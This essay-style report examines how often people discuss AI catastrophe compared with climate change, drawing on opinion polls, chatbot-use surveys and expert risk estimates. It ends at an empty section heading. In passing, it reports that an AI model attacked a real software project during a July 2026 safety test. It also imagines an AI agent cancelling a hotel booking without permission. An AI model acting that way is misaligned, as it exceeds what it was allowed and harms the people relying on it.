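In the April 2026 survey by the Yale and George Mason centres, 46% of Americans agreed that they had personally experienced the effects of global warming and 53% disagreed, but only 31% discussed global warming at least occasionally. Even if everyone in that 31% had experienced the effects, about a third of the people who had experienced them would still rarely or never discuss global warming.

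Whether people say they have experienced global warming also depends on how they interpret the weather. Two neighbours can live through the same heat wave, and only the one who already believes in global warming will report having experienced it. This could be why studies of self-reported experience get different results from studies of measured local weather. Latkin and colleagues cite a review in which 27 of 32 papers found a link between self-reported weather experience and opinions about climate change. They describe the evidence for a link with measured weather as much more mixed.

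The results for measured weather are mostly small or absent:

- Sansone (2026), in *Come Rain or Shine*, used the timing of interviews in a long-running British household survey and found that extreme heat raised concern about climate change by about 3% of its average level. The effect faded within two to three months, and exposure sustained over several years worked in the opposite direction.
- Visconti and Young (2024), in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, followed Americans through three waves of a survey. Of the several kinds of extreme weather they examined, including storms, floods and hurricanes, only fires had a significant effect, and it was small.
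- *Enduring Extremes?* matched a representative American sample to National Weather Service data and found no link between tornadoes, hurricanes or floods and beliefs about climate change.

*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (2025) uses data from 71,922 people in 68 countries. People who attributed extreme weather to climate change were more likely to support climate policies, perhaps partly because people who already favour such policies are more likely to blame climate change for a storm. Exposure to most types of extreme weather did not predict support, which suggests that living through an event does little by itself to change people's views on climate policy.

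All of these researchers measured opinions rather than conversations. A heat wave could start many conversations and change almost no minds, so their results do not show that weather is a poor cue for conversation. They do suggest that AI safety advocates lose less than they might think by having no equivalent to the weather. It is a bigger problem for advocates that the effect in Britain faded quickly, because hot weather returns regularly and AI events do not.

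### Possible openings for AI

Ideally, a topic that opens a conversation about AI catastrophe would recur, be something both people have noticed, be safe to mention, and have some connection to catastrophe. The AI events of 2026 tend to have some of these features but lack others.

News of AI systems misbehaving has the closest connection to AI risk, because such incidents bear directly on whether people can keep control of AI. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI model attacked a real software project, though the institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. But hardly anyone experiences these incidents, and a person who mentions one at dinner may first have to explain what an AI agent is and why it had access to the internet. The speaker then has to sound competent in front of people who may disagree, which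 is what Geiger and Swim's students wanted to avoid.

Job losses are much closer to daily life. In *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), Axios reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. The researchers named AI as a possible cause. They also found that the gap came from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs. This makes it harder to notice, because a job that was never created has no date attached to it, unlike a layoff or a heat wave.

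Families do notice when a graduate cannot find work, and many people already worry about AI and jobs. In the Anthropic survey that the climate campaigner cited, job loss was a much more common concern than rogue AI. But someone who has been looking for work for a year may not want to hear job loss used to introduce the topic of human extinction, much as flood victims may not want to hear about carbon emissions. A conversation that begins with jobs may also stay there, since unemployment is a serious subject in itself.

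Cyberattacks are easier to complain about. A data breach can affect many customers of the same shop or bank at once, and few people take offence when someone grumbles about it. Attacks also recur. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring.

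However, victims of a breach cannot see whether the attacker used AI. The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. A listener can fairly reply that criminals were stealing passwords long before AI agents existed. Everyday use of chatbots is a more familiar way to start the conversation than any of these events, although people may then talk about AI without ever discussing catastrophe.

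### Blaming AI for a single event

A run of technology failures in November 2026 came closer to weather than anything else that year. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. Many people were affected in the same week and could complain about it to each other.

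The outages drew attention to AI, but the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. AI was indirectly connected, because organisations were hurrying to patch software flaws that it had found, and hurried patches can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this hurried patching.

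Climate scientists have a similar problem with individual heat waves, which also happened before humans warmed the planet. Their usual solution is to estimate how much more likely warming made the event. They compare models of today's climate with models of a climate without human emissions. Suppose that a certain heat wave would have come once in 50 years without warming, and now comes once in 10. Its chance in any year has risen from 2% to 10%, so it is five times as likely, and warming accounts for four-fifths of the present risk:

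(0.10 − 0.02) ÷ 0.10 = 0.8

A speaker can say that climate change made a heat wave five times as likely without claiming that it was the only cause. Boudet's team found that communities were more likely to discuss climate change after events that scientists could attribute to it with more confidence.

The same estimate would be hard to make for outages. Physics gives climate scientists a good idea of how the atmosphere would behave without the extra greenhouse gases, but nobody has a comparable model of how banks and airports would run their computers without AI. However, engineers can often trace an outage to a particular fault, which meteorologists cannot do for a heat wave.

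This makes AI riskier to blame. Someone who told friends that week that AI had grounded the planes could have been contradicted within days, and would have looked less competent the next time the subject came up. The accurate version, that AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them, is easier to defend but needs much more explaining than a remark about the heat.

### News in place of experience

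Most people will learn about AI incidents from the news, so it matters whether news coverage can prompt conversation in place of personal experience. Orr and colleagues found that media exposure predicted talking about global warming, which gives some reason for optimism.

Changes over time point the same way, though less clearly. The share of Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least once a month fell from a peak of 57% in 2021 and 2022 to 39% in April 2026. Over the same period, the share who hear people they know talk about it that often also fell by about a third, from 25% to 17%. The planet did not cool in those years, so a shortage of unusual weather is unlikely to be the reason. But the share who say they discuss global warming at least occasionally fell less, from 35% in 2021, according to Kluger, to 31% in April 2026. Political events could also have reduced both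 coverage and conversation.

People can avoid news about AI much more easily than they can avoid a heat wave. *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage* surveyed 586 Americans and scored each from 2 to 10 on how much they avoided the subject of climate change. Each point towards less avoidance went with 41% higher odds of being willing to talk to friends about climate change after some training (interval 22% to 64%). News coverage may therefore give the most cues to people who would have talked anyway.

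Two friends are also less likely to have read the same news story than to have experienced the same weather. If only one has read it, that person has to retell it, and the other has to decide whether to believe it. Both friends will already know about a very large story, but such stories do not last. Latkin and colleagues cite nine years of American data in which media coverage raised concern about climate change only for short periods. AI safety advocates would need coverage that keeps returning to the subject and explains its connection with catastrophe each time.

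### Are small harms evidence of catastrophe?

Heat waves are part of the process that climate scientists warn about. They become more frequent and hotter as greenhouse gases build up, so a listener who accepts that climate change is contributing to today's heat waves has also learned something about the future. Today's AI harms are less closely related to AI catastrophe. For example, a company that replaces its copywriters with AI puts people out of work, but it still controls the AI.

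A small harm is evidence of a coming catastrophe only if it is more likely in a world where catastrophe is coming than in one where it isn't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that humans will permanently lose control of AI. She also thinks that, if they are going to, the chance of an incident by now in which an AI attacks something without permission is 90%. If they are not, she puts it at 60%, because developers would still make mistakes before learning to prevent them. After hearing about such an incident, her estimate should rise to about 14%:

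(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.14

Now suppose she thinks widespread job losses are 80% likely in either case, since an AI that people fully control could still do office work. News of job losses should then leave her estimate at 10%, because it shows that AI has become capable, which she had already assumed. An outage that AI did not cause should not change her estimate either.

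The figures are invented, and people who disagree about AI risk would dispute them. Someone who expects developers to learn from their mistakes might be reassured by a harmless incident in a test. Someone who expects an AI to behave well until it is powerful enough to resist correction would learn little from years without incidents.

A cue can start a conversation without being evidence. Someone can remark on the weather and then turn to evidence such as long temperature records. Similarly, someone could mention the grounded flights, say that AI was not to blame, and then ask how much people should rely on systems they do not understand. This is more honest than presenting the outage as a warning sign, and the argument would still hold if engineers traced the fault to an ordinary network failure.

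Frequent small harms could also make AI risk seem ordinary, which is the opposite of what AI safety advocates want. Latkin and colleagues point out that people quickly come to see new temperature patterns as normal, and so notice them less. If people hear about AI-assisted hacking every month and their lives go on much as before, they may conclude that AI risk means hacking, and that they can live with it.

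## Does everyday chatbot use get people talking about AI catastrophe?

Using chatbots probably gets people talking about AI, but no pollster seems to have published a figure for how often. The surveys that come closest give little reason to think that these conversations turn to catastrophe.

### How many people use chatbots

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 49% use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Polls* (2026), a blog's copy of a Futurism article, gives Pew's figure for 2024 as 33%. Before 2026, Pew asked a slightly different question, whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would have counted someone who tried one once and gave up. If the newer question leaves such people out, use has grown by more than 16 points.

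Elon University's *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a higher figure, with 65% of US adults having used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the week before its May 2026 survey, up from 52% in early 2025. Oddly, that is more people than the earlier survey found using chatbots at all, and three months of growth can hardly explain the difference. The two surveys nearly agree on ChatGPT (44% and 43%) but not on Google's Gemini, which about a quarter of adults used in the earlier survey and 38% in the Elon survey. Some people in the Elon survey may have counted the AI summaries that appear above search results, which 60% of Americans told Gottfried's team they read.

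Estimates of daily use vary less. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots every day. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 21% of respondents in April 2026 used AI tools at least daily and 31% never used them. NORC (2026), a research organisation, also found that 21% used AI daily in their personal lives in November 2025, up from 15% that April. Between a fifth and a quarter of Americans are therefore everyday users.

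Two people in a conversation may not both have used a chatbot. Among adults under 30, 66% use one, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over. If each person's use were independent of the other's, two people under 30 would both be users 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66), and a grandchild and a grandparent only 15% of the time (0.66 × 0.23). Relatives influence each other, so the true figures are probably higher. Even so, a young person who brings up chatbots to start a conversation about AI catastrophe will often be talking to an older relative who has never used one.

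### What "AI" brings to mind

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), which uses the same February survey, reports that 29% of Americans named chatbots as the first technology that comes to mind when they think of AI. Robots and science fiction came next at 8%, followed by images and videos at 7%.

Six years earlier, in March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that came to mind when they thought of AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Robots appeared in 554 answers (29%) and science fiction in 11%. Part of the change since then may come from the wording, because the 2026 question asked for a technology and the 2020 question asked for anything.

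Someone who pictures ChatGPT may think of everyday uses such as recipes, rather than the story of machines turning on people that the Terminator brings to mind. This could make catastrophe harder to bring up, although a speaker who does so is also less likely to sound as if they are describing a film. Advocates have probably not lost much, because even in 2020 only 56 of the 1,936 people (3%) mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world.

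### The missing survey

Roose and Newton (2026), in the NPR segment *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table*, assume that AI will come up at a family gathering. That is a reasonable guess, but pollsters have not checked it. In YouGov's *Thanksgiving* (2025), 31% of Americans thought they were likely to discuss politics at dinner, but the poll had no question about discussing AI.

There seems to be no AI counterpart, in any country, to the American survey question about how often people discuss global warming with family and friends. Academic researchers have come close. To explain support for AI, Choi, Lee and colleagues measured how much information about AI 1,206 US adults got from other people. *Indirect Media Effects on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* measured conversations about AI among 1,360 adults in Hong Kong to explain why people intend to use AI. Kirkpatrick, Boyd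 and Hmielowski (2025), in *Who shares about AI?*, surveyed 567 Americans about sharing information about AI online, which is different from talking to a friend.

Brewer and colleagues came closest to a count. They asked people how often they talked to family, friends or co-workers about "new kinds of technology". The possible answers were "nearly every day", "a few times a week", "a few times a month" and "less often". The paper gives only the average score (1.14) and standard deviation (0.96), but these are enough to estimate how people answered.

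Score the answers from 0 for "less often" to 3 for "nearly every day". (The paper labels the top score 4, but four answers and its own calculations fit a scale that ends at 3.) Let a, b and c be the shares of people who scored 1, 2 and 3. The average score and the average squared score are then:

a + 2b + 3c = 1.14

a + 4b + 9c = 0.96² + 1.14² ≈ 2.22

Multiplying the first line by 1.5 and subtracting half of the second removes c and leaves a + b ≈ 0.60, so about 60% of people gave one of the two middle answers. Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2b + 6c ≈ 1.08, so c is at most 0.18. Between 60% and 78% of Americans therefore talked about new technology at least a few times a month, at least three times the 20% who discussed global warming that often in November 2025.

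This measure is generous, though, because new technology includes phones, cars and televisions, and the question counted co-workers as well as family and friends. The researchers also asked it in the second half of March 2020, when COVID-19 had just closed many offices and schools and families were learning to make video calls. The result suggests that people find technology easy to talk about, but it is little evidence that they talk about AI and no evidence that they talk about catastrophe.

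People who use chatbots heavily are not always open about it. YouGov found that 28% of Americans who use AI tools several times a day have hidden their use from a partner or family member, as have 18% of those who use them once a day. Someone who has hidden their use once may still talk about AI at other times.

Awareness of AI is also a poor substitute for data on conversations. According to the Pew Research Center, 96% of Americans have heard at least a little about AI, and the share who have heard a lot rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. A campaigner can use figures like these to estimate how many people would understand a remark about AI, but not how many people make one.

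We can't infer how many people discuss AI catastrophe from how many are concerned about it either. If the ratio of people talking to people worried were the same for AI as for global warming (31% to 66%), the 73% who are concerned about a threat to human survival would imply that about 34% discuss it (73 × 31 ÷ 66). But this assumes that the climate ratio applies to AI, which a survey would need to test. A pollster could do this cheaply by asking the climate question twice more, once about AI in general and once about the risk that AI threatens human survival.

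### Using AI, jobs, misuse and catastrophe

The pollster would need both questions because "talking about AI" covers several different conversations. One friend recommends a chatbot for planning meals, another wonders whether their daughter should still train as a translator, and a third mentions criminals faking a relative's voice. All three would truthfully say they talk about AI, but none has mentioned AI getting out of human control.

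People have more everyday experience to draw on when they talk about using AI than when they talk about other aspects of it. In YouGov's April survey, 60% of people had used AI to look up the answer to a question, 25% to get recipes or cooking advice, and 25% to get advice on a personal matter. Conversations about these uses may encourage others to use AI without making them concerned about it. In the Hong Kong survey, people who talked about AI with others differed from those who didn't in how much attention they thought other people pay to AI in the media. Those perceptions shaped their beliefs about whether others use AI (descriptive norms) and whether others approve of using it (injunctive norms), which influenced whether they intended to use it for work or learning.

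Job loss is also a separate subject from AI catastrophe. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to YouGov (2026), but that could happen without people losing control of AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) is the best recent evidence on misuse and catastrophe. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

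These answers are compatible, and at least 25% of Americans (73 + 52 − 100) must be both concerned about human survival and more concerned about human misuse than about autonomous agents. Some misuse would also be catastrophic, for example if terrorists used AI to design a disease that killed millions of people. But when an advocate brings up AI escaping human control, many listeners will probably be thinking of criminals or hostile governments. The advocate and these listeners will agree that AI is dangerous, and may not notice for some time that they mean different dangers.

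The 73% figure also measures how people respond when a pollster raises the subject, not whether they think of it unprompted, and the poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. When the Pew Research Center asked its open question, only 4% answered with any negative view of AI. That question asked for a technology, so it would have missed some worries. Still, a concern that people express only when asked will not start many conversations.

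### An easy opening, or too ordinary to fear?

Familiarity with chatbots could help or hinder advocates who want people to talk about AI catastrophe. It could help if chatbots give people an easy way into the subject, as the weather sometimes does for climate change. People use chatbots repeatedly and can complain about them without taking a position on human extinction. But people may also judge AI by the AI they know. If it writes birthday poems and apologises when corrected, a warning about catastrophe may sound stranger with each month that passes without harm.

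Both could be right, since the first is about how much people talk and the second about how much they fear. People could talk about AI constantly while fewer and fewer of them worried about it. Advocates who counted only conversations would then wrongly think they were succeeding.

Rainie and Anderson found that 45% of language model users felt curious always or very often when they thought about AI, while only 13% felt anxious and 9% threatened that often. This fits the pessimistic expectation. Yet 69% of all adults in the same survey thought AI would weaken the bonds between people. Since 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, at least 34% (69 + 65 − 100) had both used one and expected this harm, which is more than half of those users. Many people evidently like their own chatbot and still fear what AI will do to everyone else, although weaker bonds are a much smaller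 harm than catastrophe.

A better test would compare how worried chatbot users and non-users are about human survival, but pollsters don't seem to have published one. Gottfried and colleagues provide an indirect comparison. They asked people what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years and broke down the answers by age, income and race.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect |
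|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 40% | 16% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| Aged 65 or over | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 24% | 30% |

Young adults and Asian adults are both among the groups that use chatbots most, but young adults are the most likely in the table to expect a negative effect and Asian adults are the least likely. Young adults use chatbots at the same rate as people with upper incomes, but the share expecting a negative effect is 15 points higher among young adults. Other differences between these groups seem to affect expectations more than chatbot use does, whether using chatbots reassures people or alarms them.

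Group averages can also hide what individual users think. In the table, 48% of adults under 30 expect a negative effect, but 34% of that age group do not use chatbots. The share of users who expect a negative effect could therefore be anywhere from 21%, if all the non-users expect one, to 73%, if none of them do.

Even a direct comparison of users and non-users could mislead, because worried people may avoid chatbots. In an invented group of 100 people, 40 worry about AI, and using chatbots changes nobody's mind. Half of the worried people use chatbots, as do 40 of the 60 unworried people. A pollster would find that 33% of users worry (20 of 60), compared with 50% of non-users (20 of 40), and could wrongly conclude that chatbots had calmed people down.

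It is hard to tell how many people avoid chatbots because they fear AI. Gottfried's team asked non-users about five possible reasons, and fear of AI was not one of them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, ahead of concerns about privacy and accuracy. The other two options were not knowing how to use a chatbot and fear of being judged.

A panel study that surveyed people before and after they started using chatbots would address much of this problem. Brewer and colleagues ran a panel in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. People who talked more about new technology in March did not become significantly more or less supportive of AI by the autumn (coefficient −0.04, standard error 0.03). However, talking more was associated with a less favourable change in views of AI among people who watched more science fiction, and a more favourable change among those who followed more technology news.

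One interpretation is that conversation strengthens whatever picture of AI people already have. If so, picturing chatbots instead of robots could change the effect of people's conversations about AI, as well as how easily those conversations start. The evidence for this is weak. The interactions among talking, science fiction and news together explained less than 1% of the variation in attitudes, and Choi and colleagues found no significant link between getting information about AI from other people and supporting AI.

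Polling over time is slight evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI calms people. Chatbot use has grown quickly, but the share of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives hardly changed between March and September, when it was 53%. However, six months is a short time, and the warnings about rogue agents may have offset any reassurance people got from using chatbots.

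### From a wrong ferry time to catastrophe

Talking about a chatbot's mistakes is probably the easiest way to start the conversation, because so many users have seen some themselves. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 66% of users said they check a chatbot's answers against other sources, and 51% had stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed badly or got things wrong.

Imagine a woman who tells her brother about a trip to an island. The conversation could go like this:

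1. She says that a chatbot told her the last ferry left at 9.40, when it really left at 8.15, so she had to pay for a hotel.
2. He says that a chatbot once recommended him a novel that did not exist.
3. She says that hers sounded completely sure of itself, then apologised and gave her another wrong time.
4. She says that nobody at the company typed in the wrong time. Developers train these systems instead of writing out each answer, so they cannot be certain what a system will do.
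5. She says that companies are building far more capable systems in the same way and letting them act on their own, and that people could permanently lose control of one.

Before step 4, she and her brother each describe things that happened to them, which the other can easily believe. Using a chatbot does not show him how developers build one, so at step 4 he has to take her word for it or look it up. Even many missed ferries could not establish the further claims he would have to accept at step 5, which are that the systems will become much more capable, that developers will not learn to control them in time, and that a system outside human control would do something terrible.

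He also has the obvious reply that a machine that can't read a timetable is not about to take over the world. The first three steps have made that reply stronger, because a wrong ferry time mostly suggests that AI is too weak to be dangerous. To answer him, she has to distinguish an AI that fails at a task from one that succeeds at something nobody wanted.

She could make that distinction more easily with a different story, such as one about an AI agent that cancelled the hotel booking without asking her. Fewer people have stories like that, but such stories may become more common. In the Elon survey, one in five language model users had already built an AI agent, and the share was 36% among those under 30.

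She could also start from what chatbots do well. In the same survey, 56% of users thought AI models were smarter than themselves, up from 49% in early 2025. If her brother agrees, he has already accepted part of step 5, and she can ask him how people would keep control of something smarter than they are. He may answer that his calculator is better than he is at arithmetic and has never caused him trouble. She would then need to explain how an AI that can make and carry out plans differs from a calculator, and her experience with the ferry would not help her do that.

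## What does a shorter history of concern change?

Someone who brings up climate change can say that nearly all climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Goldberg and colleagues found a weak link between discussing climate change and knowing about this agreement, which climate scientists took decades to reach and publicise. The woman in the ferry conversation cannot tell her brother that nearly all experts share her fear of losing control of AI. Public concern about AI catastrophe is only a few years old, so experts have had less time to agree, and pollsters have had less time to find out whether people stay worried.

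### Agreement among climate scientists and AI experts

Two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to review climate research for governments. By 2023 it was reporting that human activities had "unequivocally" caused global warming. The Yale and George Mason centres cite six studies that found between 90% and 100% of climate scientists are convinced of this.

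Many people still do not know that most scientists think global warming is happening. In the two centres' April 2026 survey, 54% of Americans said that most scientists think so, 25% thought scientists disagreed a lot, and 19% did not know enough to say. If only about half the public knows this after almost four decades of reports, AI experts could not expect to inform the public quickly even if they all agreed.

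AI experts have two documents that partly resemble the climate panel's reports. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show that prominent people hold this view, but nobody can calculate what percentage of experts agree without knowing how many others would have refused to sign. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is more like a climate panel report because it reviews the research. It covers threats from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control, but it describes wide disagreement among experts about loss of control.

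Surveys show that AI experts' estimates of the risk vary widely. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers. For example, five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would produce the same median and mean.

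*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Part of its evidence is a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. But this means that most of them gave a lower chance.

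Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, whether they agreed with nine statements. The results included:

- 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.
- 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.
- 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about.

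At least 20% (77 + 43 − 100) agreed with both of the first two statements. An expert can easily agree with both, because the first calls for concern without specifying the size of the risk. The 42% may also be out of date, because AI has advanced quickly since the survey.

Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and concerned experts may have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely as the others, the share of everyone emailed who thought researchers should be concerned would be about 63%, instead of the 77% among those who replied. That would still be a majority, but far from the near-unanimity of climate scientists.

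Field found that experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may be unable to control. Some experts hold views similar to those of the brother who compared AI to his calculator. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Reading about this research may have made people more worried, or worried people may have been more likely to read about it.

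### The newest expert surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts read each other's anonymous reasons and could change their ratings. On average, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The average estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, was 21.5%.

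These figures use a lower threshold for catastrophe than the 2023 median of 5%, which may be partly why they seem much more alarming. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in damage, or did comparable harm to something like democracy. A cyberattack that caused enough financial damage could count without killing anyone. The experts were also willing to spend three rounds rating AI risks, so they had probably thought about those risks more than a typical AI researcher has.

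The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used a much higher threshold. It asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years (more than 800 million people today). The table gives the median answers for two possible futures. With slow progress, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

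| Progress in AI | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts thus agreed more about the direction of the risk than about its size. Both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. The question also left out part of AI catastrophe risk, since people could permanently lose control of AI without a tenth of humanity dying.

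### What could a speaker say instead of "97% agree"?

The closest equivalent, "Most experts expect a catastrophe", is false. The median researcher gave a 5% chance in 2023, and the median expert in the 2026 panel gave no more than 10% even with rapid progress. People who spend a lot of time with others who worry about AI could easily believe it, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median answer before a public event on the subject at Harvard University was between 40% and 60%.

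The true figures could also make some listeners less worried. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Learning that the median researcher had put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% would give those voters a reason to worry less. The average American underestimates agreement among climate scientists, so the true figure usually makes people more concerned about climate change, whereas the AI figures could make them more or less concerned.

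"Many experts think the risk deserves priority" has much better support. The signatures on the 2023 statement back it directly, and Field's 77% and the 38% of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome are consistent with it. It also fits the low medians, because a risk can deserve priority without being likely, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

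The word "many" weakens this message because a sceptical listener can reply that many experts also think the risks are overstated, and Field's survey supports that too.

The statement "Leading developers themselves warn of it" is true and easy to check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of companies developing the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Such warnings may be convincing because they seem to go against the speakers' own interests.

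But many listeners will not trust the people who gave these warnings. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A distrustful listener may suspect executives of exaggerating AI's power to attract investors, or of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals. The same distrust could also make people want someone else to oversee the companies. In that poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. So the warnings may help a speaker argue for regulation even when they do little to persuade a listener that the risk is large.

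A speaker could also quote experts on smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public for the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the public said 35%. Of these facts, this one is most like the climate consensus, because most experts on the panel think such an event is more likely than not and the public underestimates the risk. However, an event that kills 50 people is not an AI catastrophe, and a speaker who blurred the two would mislead the listener.

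The woman in the ferry conversation could accurately tell her brother that most AI researchers do not expect a catastrophe, but that many think the chance is high enough to make preventing one a priority. This is harder to remember than "97% of climate scientists agree", and he may remember only the first half.

### Climate worry lasted, but talking did not grow

Climate change also offers a longer record of conversation. The American surveys began in November 2008, and the share of people who discuss global warming with family and friends at least occasionally has not grown steadily since then. Two early figures in the table are calculated from changes that the Sightline Institute, a think tank in the Pacific Northwest, reported for April 2013.

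| Survey | Discuss global warming at least occasionally |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | 41% |
| September 2012 | 29% |
| April 2013 | 33% |
| March 2015 | 26% |
| October 2015 | 35% |
| April 2026 | 31% |

The share was 10 points lower in April 2026 than at the start. People who rarely or never discuss global warming outnumbered those who discuss it more often by 38 points, the widest gap since spring 2016.

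Fewer people discuss global warming even though more are worried about it. Between October 2015 and April 2026, the share who discussed it at least occasionally fell from 35% to 31%, while the share who were at least somewhat worried rose from 57% to 66%.

This may seem to conflict with Orr and colleagues' finding that worried people talk more, but both can be true. Suppose that in 2015, 48% of worried people and 18% of everyone else discussed global warming at least occasionally. With 57% of people worried, about 35% of the public would be talking:

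0.57 × 0.48 + 0.43 × 0.18 ≈ 0.35

Now suppose that by 2026 these rates had fallen to 40% and 14%. Worried people would still talk much more than others, but the total would fall to 31% even though more people were worried:

0.66 × 0.40 + 0.34 × 0.14 ≈ 0.31

If the original rates had held, the extra worry would have raised the total to about 38%. The rates are invented, but they show how something that discourages everyone from talking can outweigh a rise in worry.

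Less media coverage is one possible explanation. Americans hear about global warming in the media less often than they did in 2021 and 2022, and a third now never hear anyone they know talk about it. The public does not seem to have lost interest, since 74% said they were at least a little interested in news about the causes of global warming, and 76% in news about its effect on the cost of living. These answers may overstate people's interest, however, because saying you are interested takes less effort than reading an article.

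Worry alone has not kept people talking about climate change, so AI safety advocates should not assume it will keep people talking about AI. AI is constantly in the news now, but if that coverage declines as climate coverage did, people could talk about AI less even if they remain just as worried.

### Why newer opinions may be less stable

People may not remain as worried about AI, however. Psychologists distinguish strong attitudes, which last and resist persuasion, from weak ones. An attitude tends to be stronger if the person considers the subject important, knows a lot about it and has often thought about it. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that many people have no fixed opinion ready when a pollster calls and answer according to whatever considerations come to mind.

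An invented example shows why this would make newer opinions easier to change. A man remembers 20 things he has heard about climate change, 12 of them worrying, and five about AI catastrophe, three of them worrying. The worrying share is 60% for both. He then hears two reassuring stories about each subject, and the share falls to 55% for climate change (12 of 22) and 43% for AI (3 of 7). Two worrying stories about each would also have moved his view of AI more, from 60% to 71%, compared with 64% for climate change.

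Newer opinions may also fade sooner for the same reason. If the man heard all three worrying things about AI in the same month and then forgot two, he would have little left to worry about. Forgetting two of the 12 worrying things about climate change would make much less difference.

### Has concern about AI catastrophe lasted?

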